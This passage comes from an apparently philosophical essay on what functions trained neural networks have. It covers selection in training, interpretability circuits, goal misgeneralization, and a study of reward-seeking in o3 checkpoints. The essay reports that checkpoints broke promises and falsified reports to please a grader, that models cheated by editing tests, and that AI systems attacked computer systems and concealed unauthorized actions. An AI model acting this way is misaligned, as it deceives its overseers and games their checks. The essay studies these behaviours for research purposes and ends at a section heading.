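The average of ω × *s* is (1.6 + 1.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.7. The average of *s* is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Counting directly gives the same result, since the share of polite outputs rises by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

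The full equation has a second term, for cases in which the scores themselves change:

change in *T* = covariance of ω and *s* + average of (ω × change in *s*)

Soubki and colleagues call the first term selection and the second transmission. A polite sentence remains polite whatever happens to the network, so transmission is zero for traits of the output. It can be nonzero for traits inside the network, such as how strongly a pattern of activity appears while the network produces an output. If *s* measured such a pattern, and training weakened the pattern in output A from 1 to 0.5, transmission would be 0.25 × 1.6 × (−0.5) = −0.2. This would exactly cancel the selection term, so someone who measured only the average would see no change.

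The equation cannot show that training is selection in the sense that matters for functions. It follows from the definitions of probability and covariance, so it would hold even if somebody changed the probabilities by throwing dice. It also cannot be used to predict the next step before that step has taken place. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as a way to account for changes in a trait, not to forecast them.

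### Traits that spread without being the target

The equation is useful for studying what Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiker traits, which become more or less common in training although the reward does not explicitly target them. They compare these traits to changes in the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

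Their first experiment used a table of probabilities instead of a neural network. The table covered 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, or 8,192 pairs. Each pair had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of earning a reward. Some pairs also had a trait, which was more common among high-quality pairs in one version of the experiment and among low-quality pairs in the other. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when it went with high quality and less common when it went with low quality, although it had no influence on the reward in either version.

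In the second experiment, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to answer four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Most versions of the training included a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

To measure whether a model followed hints, the researchers used 512 other questions and showed each one with two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested another wrong option. The difference is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them. After training, the results were:

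| Share of correct hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Models trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly when no hint appeared, so the models were capable of learning the arithmetic. For each version of the training, the change the researchers calculated with the Price equation was within 0.016 of the change they measured directly. Because the equation itself could not have failed, this agreement shows that their sampling method works.

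The third experiment tracked traits inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it learned to solve word problems. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many simpler features, provided 32,768 features. The experiment followed the five that correlated most strongly with correct answers at the start, the five that correlated most strongly with wrong answers, and five that correlated with neither. Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within three to five updates, although the model's training accuracy kept rising, from about 16% at the start to 63% at the end. The calculated and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

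In that experiment the researchers trained only the later layers, so the activity they measured could not change for a given piece of text, and a feature became more active because the model wrote different text. When they trained every layer, transmission mattered too. It was about 55% as large as the total change for features associated with correct answers, but only about 2% for those associated with wrong answers. One feature became less active overall even though selection favoured it. Early in each of three runs, selection raised its activity by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15.

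### Whether hint-following was selected for

On the selected-effects account, a trait has a function only if there was selection *for* it, meaning that it spread because of what it caused. A covariance cannot show this. In the example with four outputs, suppose that A and B are also the correct answers. Correctness then has the scores 1, 1, 0, 0, and its covariance with ω is 0.2, the same as for politeness. If the grader rewards correctness, politeness spread only because it accompanied correctness, like the green colour of the smallest balls in Sober's toy. If the grader rewards politeness, the reverse is true. To find out which it rewards, one would have to change one property without the other, for example by making the correct answers rude and seeing whether they still scored well.

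Soubki and colleagues' examples show how easily hitchhiking can be confused with selection for a trait. They introduce hitchhiking with the long-tailed widowbird, whose tail they describe as correlated with reproductive success without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment they cite, males mated more after a researcher glued extra feathers to their tails, which suggests that long tails were selected for. The trait in their table of probabilities does hitchhike, because they defined the reward so that it doesn't depend on that trait.

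Hint-following seems to be more like the widowbird's tail. A model that cannot yet do the arithmetic is right 25% of the time if it guesses, but 75% of the time if it copies hints that are right 75% of the time. Copying then produces the correct answers that earn the reward. The rule for giving rewards did not include hints, but natural selection has no rule about stripes either. Zebras have stripes because stripes deterred flies, and some of these models may follow hints because following hints produced correct answers. If so, hint-following was selected for and has the function of producing correct answers.

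The results support this, because changing how often the hints were right changed whether the trait spread. No model learned to follow hints that were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing. The evidence is not strong, since each version had only three runs, and even when 90% of the hints were right, one run did not end up following nearly all of the wrong ones. That model may have learned more of the arithmetic. Once a model can answer 99% of the questions by itself, copying hints that are right 90% of the time lowers its reward. The value of copying depends on what else the model can do, much as the value of fighting for a hawk depends on how many other hawks there are.

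A trait can therefore be selected for even if the reward does not target it. Soubki and colleagues' term "hitchhiker trait" covers both the fox's floppy ears and the model's use of hints, but only the use of hints has a function on the selected-effects account. When a model copies a wrong hint, it fails to do what hint-following is for, even though the copying mechanism is working just as it did in training. The features in the third experiment could be of either kind. A feature's correlation with correct answers at the start does not show whether it helped to produce them, and finding out would require strengthening or suppressing the feature.

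Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output has an unwanted trait. The penalty would work against either kind of trait, but its side effects could differ. Penalising politeness in the earlier example would do no harm if only correctness earned the reward. Penalising agreement with hints would also discourage correct answers when the hint was right.

### Predicting which traits will spread

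To forecast a change instead of accounting for it, one needs an assumption about how rewards alter probabilities. The simplest is that an output gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average:

ω = 1 + *k* × (reward − average reward)

Here *k* sets the size of the step. Biologists use the same idea, under the name of replicator dynamics, for types that multiply according to their success. Putting this ω into the Price equation gives

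change in *T* = *k* × (covariance of reward and *s*)

In the example with four outputs, let the rewards be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and *k* be 1.2. The covariance of reward and politeness is 1/6, so the change is 1.2 × 1/6 = 0.2, the same as before, but this time one could have calculated it before the step.

The assumption treats outputs as separate, so that rewarding one affects the others only by reducing the probability left for them. This is roughly true of a lookup table, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a model more likely to check its work on one problem may make it more likely to do so on many others. Which traits spread therefore depends partly on how widely a strategy applies.

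Van der Weij and colleagues address this question in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), which sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread in reinforcement learning. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. This is plausible because variety limits how often a narrow trick can be rewarded. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at a single task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the model instead makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the trick can earn a reward only ten times, while a strategy that works on every task can still earn one 1,000 times.

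Careful reasoning is one such general strategy, and reward-seeking is another. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader will score highly, even when users or developers want something else. If reward-seeking spread because it earned high scores on many different tasks, the selected-effects account would give it the function of earning high scores. No developer would have to intend this, just as nobody had to intend for some of Soubki and colleagues' models to follow hints. The prediction applies to a kind of training that is becoming common. Reflection, for example, trained its model on tasks that included software engineering, mathematics, web searches and professional office work.

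## The view that a network's functions lie in its present workings or its use

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by what its internal parts do, and they usually assign functions to those parts without asking what training favoured. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, because the parts take on specialised roles that programmers do not usually anticipate. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, likewise treats a part's function as its role in a mechanism, as Craver does for the heart.

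### How researchers find a part's function

An investigation usually involves four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour to explain.
2. Look for parts whose activity might cause it.
3. Change the activity of those parts and measure what happens to the behaviour.
4. Describe what each part contributes and how the contributions fit together.

For the third step, researchers can set a part's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs or with the part's output for a different input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate the last method on a network that identifies sounds. They played it a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one early module with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner.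 The module therefore affects which sound the network reports, but the experiment does not show what the module does with the sound, which requires the fourth step.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, carried out all four steps on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model tends to favour "Mary" over "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other (e^3.56).

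GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one place in the text to another. At each word, a head gives that word and each earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on information mainly from the words with the largest weights. Every layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input and from which the model finally calculates a score for each possible next word.

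Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. They made control sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name was the right answer. They then ran the model on an ordinary sentence while replacing one head's output with its output for the control sentence, but only along a chosen route, such as the route from that head to the final scores. If the right name lost its lead, the head had been helping along that route. They found 26 heads that take part, which they call a circuit. Its main steps are:

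| Heads | Contribution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token and induction heads | Signal where the repeated name, John, first appeared | Changing the position in their signal did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the output of the next group |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the next group's attention away from John | Without their signal, the next group attended more to John and less to Mary |
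| Name mover heads | Copy the name they attend to | When fed a name, they put it among the five likeliest outputs over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |

In Cummins's analysis, the system is GPT-2 small, the capacity to explain is choosing Mary over John, and the function of the name mover heads is to copy a name. Wang and colleagues have evidence for both conditions in his definition. The copying test shows that the heads can copy names. To test whether the explanation is correct, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. The right name still led by about 3.10, or 87% of the original difference.

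If the model rules John out because his name appears twice, then mentioning Mary twice should also cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John had no such effect. None of these tests used information about how GPT-2 was trained.

As with the heart, the function depends on the capacity that the researchers chose. Induction heads are best known for continuing repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they make B more likely after the next A. In this circuit, they help locate the first John. How the researchers state the capacity matters too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of such prompts right, probably because the paper counts any next word other than the right name as a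 mistake. An explanation of why the model prefers Mary to John need not explain why it sometimes continues with neither.

The circuit is also only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues left the model's other main components, its layers of neurons, running normally. When they switched off every one of these layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Whether neurons are good parts

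To say what a part does, one must first decide what the parts are. The parts that engineers build into the architecture include attention heads and neurons, which are the simple units in the layers between the heads. Anthropic (2023) considered neurons poor parts for this purpose because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, whose features may each involve many neurons.

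In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Some odd mixtures reflect a neuron's history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

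Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron's function nearly as Cummins would, by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output. Most of the neurons they studied had one such function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Relatively few neurons matter at any moment. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations under study, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

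Whether a neuron has one function can depend on whether one looks at the inputs that activate it or at its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. On a causal-role account, a part's function is what it contributes, so a neuron's effect on the output is better evidence of its function than a list of the inputs that activate it.

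Even if neurons have functions, describing them one by one may not explain how a large model works, because the model may use too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 models need at each word or word fragment to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These are the neurons needed for all of a model's predictions, and a single behaviour might need far fewer.

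A network may have no single correct set of parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and argue that the best way to divide a network depends on the purpose of the research. Cummins's definition allows any division that explains the capacity. Some divisions fail to explain it, so Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis to test. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, some neurons respond selectively to features of a task. Researchers who excluded those neurons could still read the same features from the activity of the rest, so an account that cited only the selective neurons would have missed much of how the brain holds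 the information.

An etiological account has to identify parts too. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) considers the idea that training selects among circuits as nature selects among organisms, and concludes that the hard problem is saying where one circuit ends and another begins. Knowing a network's training history does not by itself solve that problem.

### When other parts take over

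Removing a part can be misleading about what it does. Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the right name's lead fell by only 5%. They found that eight backup heads had taken over, which contribute little to the answer when the name movers are working. Someone relying only on the removal experiment would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

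McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the most likely next word. Its total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output and rerun the later layers. If a layer adds 3 to the score, but a later layer adds 2 more than usual when the first layer's output is replaced, the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is only 1. The two measures disagreed in most layers, and the direct effect was usually larger.

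Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random and so rewards a network for working without them. If they were right, an etiological account could give the backup heads the function of keeping the network working when other parts fail. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair must have some other cause, at least in that model.

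The backup heads are an awkward case for Cummins's account. They can copy names, but an explanation of how the intact model chooses Mary does not need to mention them. They have a function only relative to a different capacity, the ability to still choose Mary after damage. In this they resemble the dormant species in a forest. However, storms do happen to forests, whereas a network in ordinary use does not lose its name mover heads.

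Later research has made removal experiments harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda that self-repair is only partial and varies in extent between inputs, so researchers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount. In September 2026, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues reported in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers also counteract each other in intact models. In five of the seven model families they studied, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream.

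They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two contributions point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposite. The average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If two such contributions are equally large, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The correction also grows and shrinks with the contribution it corrects. If a layer adds 10 units and the next takes 2 away, removing the first layer may therefore lower the total by only 8, because there is no longer anything to correct. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add possible features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. The effect does not appear in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there.

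Removal can also exaggerate a part's role. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing normally when researchers suddenly silence one brain region, but recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change disturbs other regions the song depends on. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance, which a part has if changing it changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the part performs. To establish a role, researchers need a prediction that would fail if the part did something else.

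One of Wang and colleagues' experiments meets this standard. The early heads in the circuit could have been signalling either the name "John" or its position. Changing the position in the signal caused most of the drop in performance, whereas changing only the names had less than 8% of the effect of replacing the S-inhibition heads' output. Removing the early heads could not have shown which of the two they were signalling.

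Researchers can also try to rebuild a mechanism. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons that detect curves in an image classifier. They first used artificial images to check that the neurons responded to curves in general and not only to a few curved objects. They then traced how earlier neurons combine short line segments into curves, and set the weights of a new network by hand to do the same. The original circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but the handmade version responded to images very similarly. Rebuilding gives stronger evidence than removal, since a mistaken account of the parts would probably not have produced a working copy. So far, researchers have rebuilt mechanisms only for simple capacities like this one.

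### Functions from design and use

These experiments show what a part contributes, but not what it is supposed to contribute. In Cummins's terms, nothing makes "Mary" the correct answer except that the researchers chose to explain how the model arrives at it. A proposal presented at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, takes the missing standard from people's purposes. It defines deployment functions at two levels:

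- **System:** an AI system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
- **Component:** a component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function G by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. If a group of units helps by tracking which country a question is about, then tracking the country is the group's function. These functions don't depend on training history, so an untrained network whose random weights happened to match the chatbot's would have the same functions once somebody used it for the same job.

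In a 2024 paper, *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, C. Hurshman argued that such components do not get functions from their designers' intentions. According to the conference abstract, engineers do not know how the components of an opaque network work, so they lack the beliefs they would need to give each component a purpose. The designers of the old racing cars at least imagined that a tapered tail would reduce drag, whereas nobody has a comparable idea about a particular neuron.

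The reply uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but they did want concrete that would withstand the sea. According to the proposal, a part's functions are whatever it in fact does towards the purpose people intend for the whole, so forming the plates was a function of the minerals.

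This answers Hurshman if a purpose for the whole is enough to give its parts functions. Kitcher made a similar assumption about the screw that falls into a machine, and Godfrey-Smith's objection about lucky benefits applies here too. If a component that formed for some unrelated reason happens to help a hospital's letter-writing system, helping is its deployment function. That is harmless for someone who wants to know how the system writes letters, but this function does not explain why the component is there. The concrete example does not clearly favour the proposal over an etiological account. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because its concrete lasted, the minerals were in later batches partly because of their effects in earlier ones.

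### Three requirements

The proposal sets three requirements for an account of function that is to explain what a network's internal states represent:

1. **Normativity:** a component can malfunction, and does not merely play a different role when it fails.
2. **Misrepresentation:** a component can have the function of carrying information about something and get it wrong.
3. **Explanatory relevance:** the functions are the ones that interpretability researchers need.

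Deployment functions are meant to meet the first requirement because a system with a purpose is supposed to behave in a certain way, and a component malfunctions if it fails to make its "characteristic contribution" to that behavior. The second requirement follows from the first. For example, if a group of units has the function of tracking which country a question is about, and it confuses Austria with Australia, it has misrepresented the country.

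The definition of a component's function does not quite account for malfunction. It gives a component the function of doing F if the component contributes by doing F, so a component that fails to do F seems to have no such function to fail at. Cummins's definition has the same difficulty with a heart that cannot pump. The word "characteristic" suggests comparing what a component does on one occasion with what it usually does. That works well for a network, which runs many times with the same weights. It works less well if further training permanently disables the component. One would then have to compare the component with its earlier version, which brings in some history, though not a history of selection.

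A system can also fail when every component does what it usually does. When a text mentions Mary twice, the heads that detect repeated names may be working as they always do, but the model tends to choose the wrong name more often. The heads, like a swimmer's lungs, are in conditions that do not suit them. If both the system and its components have functions, one can say that the system failed without having to find a broken part.

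The proposal is meant to improve on etiological accounts in meeting the third requirement. Interpretability researchers mostly want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models, and for these purposes it matters what a component does for the model's present task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, for example, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose.

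But the same study compares models before and after further training and finds that the training reused functions that neurons already had. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team also needs to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour. Researchers with these aims care about training history, so the third requirement does not exclude etiological functions from interpretability. It shows only that researchers do not need them for every purpose.

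### Conflicting users and the network's own aims

The many users of a general-purpose model may want incompatible things from it. Suppose a developer designs a model to refuse requests for help with breaking into computers, and a user disguises such a request to get the help. The definition covers both design and use, so the model has both the function of refusing and the function of helping. A group of units that detects the disguise performs its function relative to the developer's purpose but obstructs the user's. If the group fails to detect it, it malfunctions relative to the developer's purpose but not the user's.

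One could accept this and always say whose purpose a function serves. The approach is coherent, but it makes deployment functions much more like Cummins's, because the investigator chooses both which capacity to explain and whose purpose sets the standard. The standard is still real, since the developer does in fact want refusals, but there is no longer a single answer to whether the units malfunctioned.

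The problem is worse for representation, which the proposal set out to explain. One company might use a model to answer factual questions while another uses the same model to predict what most people believe. On a question that most people get wrong, an internal state that follows popular opinion would misrepresent the world for the first company and correctly represent public opinion for the second, even if the weights, prompt and activity were identical. The proposal could avoid this by putting designers' intentions above users', but the designers of a general-purpose model often intend it for whatever its users want.

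Knowing a network's deployment functions also does little to show what the network itself pursues. Lindsey reports that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and that investigations of such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If nobody designed, deployed or used the model to hide its actions, then hiding them is not a deployment function of the components that helped it do so. The account implies only that the system failed to do its job, which the investigators already know. A causal-role analysis is more useful to them because it can treat concealment as the capacity to be explained.

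A defender can fairly reply that an account of function need not be an account of goals, just as a sniffer dog's job need not reveal what the dog wants. The same is true of causal roles. Even a complete account of how a model hid an action would not show that hiding it was a goal. For that, investigators would need to know whether the model tends to reach the same result by other means when blocked or, on Butlin's view, whether it learned to act as it did because of the results of such actions.

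## Cases where training history and present behaviour diverge

Hearts usually do now what selection favoured them for doing. A trained network's present behaviour can more easily diverge from what training favoured, because people often use the network in conditions that training did not include.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers later put coins in random places, the network still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

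In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong target. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability rather than goal misgeneralization. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and kept losing points, even though its input included the points it had lost.

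An agent can often reach a goal without looking for it, so its success rate can hide a divergence between its training history and its present behaviour. In a replication called *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that chose at random between ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%, presumably because the coin was often in its path.

Langosco and colleagues also worked out a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They took an agent's path through a simple grid and compared the hypothesis that the agent was heading for some square with the hypothesis that it had no target. A path that led to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The calculation uses the agent's path and not its training, so goal-directedness here is a tendency that a system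 has now, much as it was for Nagel.

Tests of present behaviour can also separate targets that always occurred together in training. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for a wall, so the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which showed that it was heading right. But the critic, the part of the system that learns to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, with no noticeable difference whether or not a coin was there. The critic and the part that chose the moves had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same training.

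On the selected-effects account, the function of the tendency to go right depends on what it was selected for. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses a pure version of the frog puzzle, in which all and only flies are small, dark, flying things. The training levels were similar, because the coin was always at the end of the level. Unlike in the frog's case, however, people wrote the reward rule, and it rewarded reaching coins. On Millikan's view, the tendency is therefore for reaching coins, and it fails when the agent runs past one, though it has not malfunctioned, just as a swimmer's lungs do not malfunction under water. On Neander's view, the tendency may be for going right, since that is its own contribution, in which case it has not failed.

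A network can learn the wrong target even when its training contained information that distinguished it from the right one. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, agents gained a point for each apple and lost a point for colliding with a monster, while shields gave protection but no points. Agents trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around them and learned to collect shields. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples, even though apples had earned them points in training and shields never had. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

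Small changes in training can have large effects. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably. Someone might have predicted this from the situations the agent had met in training, but not from the reward rule alone.

### Predicting targets from training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such predictions systematically. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then another. They then put each of 108 agents into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects and 100 attempts per pair.

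The agents never had to choose between two objects during training, but their later choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored each object using three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

An object's colour and shape always came together in training, so the reward did not distinguish between them, but the agents still treated them differently. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. In general, shape mattered more than colour.

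An agent trained to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds. Nothing blue appeared in the second stage, so recent training had neither strengthened nor removed the tendency to seek blue things. On Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory, this tendency may have lost its function, as the ostrich's wings lost the function of flight, although the agent still seeks blue things and the ostrich can no longer fly.

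Brown and Young's prediction method, which they call latent policy gradients, simulates how an agent comes to value each feature. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises both by the same amount until the object's value reaches a fixed level. Suppose that this level is 2, that all values start at 0, and that an agent trains on a blue diamond and then on a red diamond:

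| | Blue | Red | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the blue diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After further training on the red diamond | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The red diamond is already worth 1 at the start of the second stage, because the agent values diamonds. Only 1 more is needed, and red gets half of that, so it reaches 0.5 instead of the 1 it would have reached if the agent had trained on the red diamond alone. Brown and Young found the same pattern in real agents: a repeated feature grew stronger, which limited how much a new one could gain. The blue diamond is now worth 2.5, so in this simplified version the agent should prefer its old target to its latest one.

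The full method also allows agents to learn some features faster than others, and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. Its 57 adjustable numbers are the same for every agent. Brown and Young tested it on 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects in the maze:

| Version of the method | Correct predictions of the preferred object | The same, ignoring attempts that reached neither object |
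|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Ignoring every stage but the last | 77.28% | 71.69% |

These figures leave out near-ties and are somewhat too favourable, since they come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to set the 57 numbers. But the method did almost as well on agents left out of that step, with an average error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full set and 0.368 for guessing. Earlier training therefore helps predict what an agent will pursue, though the order of the stages added little. The study covers one type of network in small mazes, with at most two stages of training, whereas language models go through more stages on far more varied material.

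### Beliefs about the grader

Language models raise a harder problem because they can form beliefs about how people will score their work. A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about the grader.

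The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked with four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved partway through training. All four came from one run of reinforcement learning that aimed at improving the model's abilities and included no safety training. The method has four steps:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite.
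2. Write a second set in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Train one copy of the checkpoint on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

For example, one copy of the checkpoint learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other copy learns the reverse. If each copy uses the marks it learned the grader prefers, the checkpoint follows the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

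The parties' preferences have to conflict because, in early trials where the researchers described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, since a model might treat them as a sign that it was being tested and change its response. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the party each model had been trained to please, but it did less well with the model trained to please users.

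On 14 coding tasks, the o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty, and in the other set this was reversed. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The checkpoints broke their promise at these rates:

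| | Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues generally compare such gaps in log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)) for a rate *R*, because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. The difference is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 1.90 − (−2.31), or about 4.2, for the late one. The pattern was similar in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

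The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on the belief that honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues found no alternative explanation that adequately accounted for the results. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, the gaps between other parties should have widened too. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, this training had raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The o3 results, however, come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

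On the selected-effects account, the rise in reward-seeking during training does not show that its function is to earn high scores. Reward-seeking might only have accompanied whatever did earn them, like some of the hitchhiker traits that Soubki and colleagues studied. Højmark and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Anthropic, which found that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. If the same is true of o3, then reward-seeking is performing its function when a checkpoint breaks a promise in order to please the grader.

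### Several motives behind one training record

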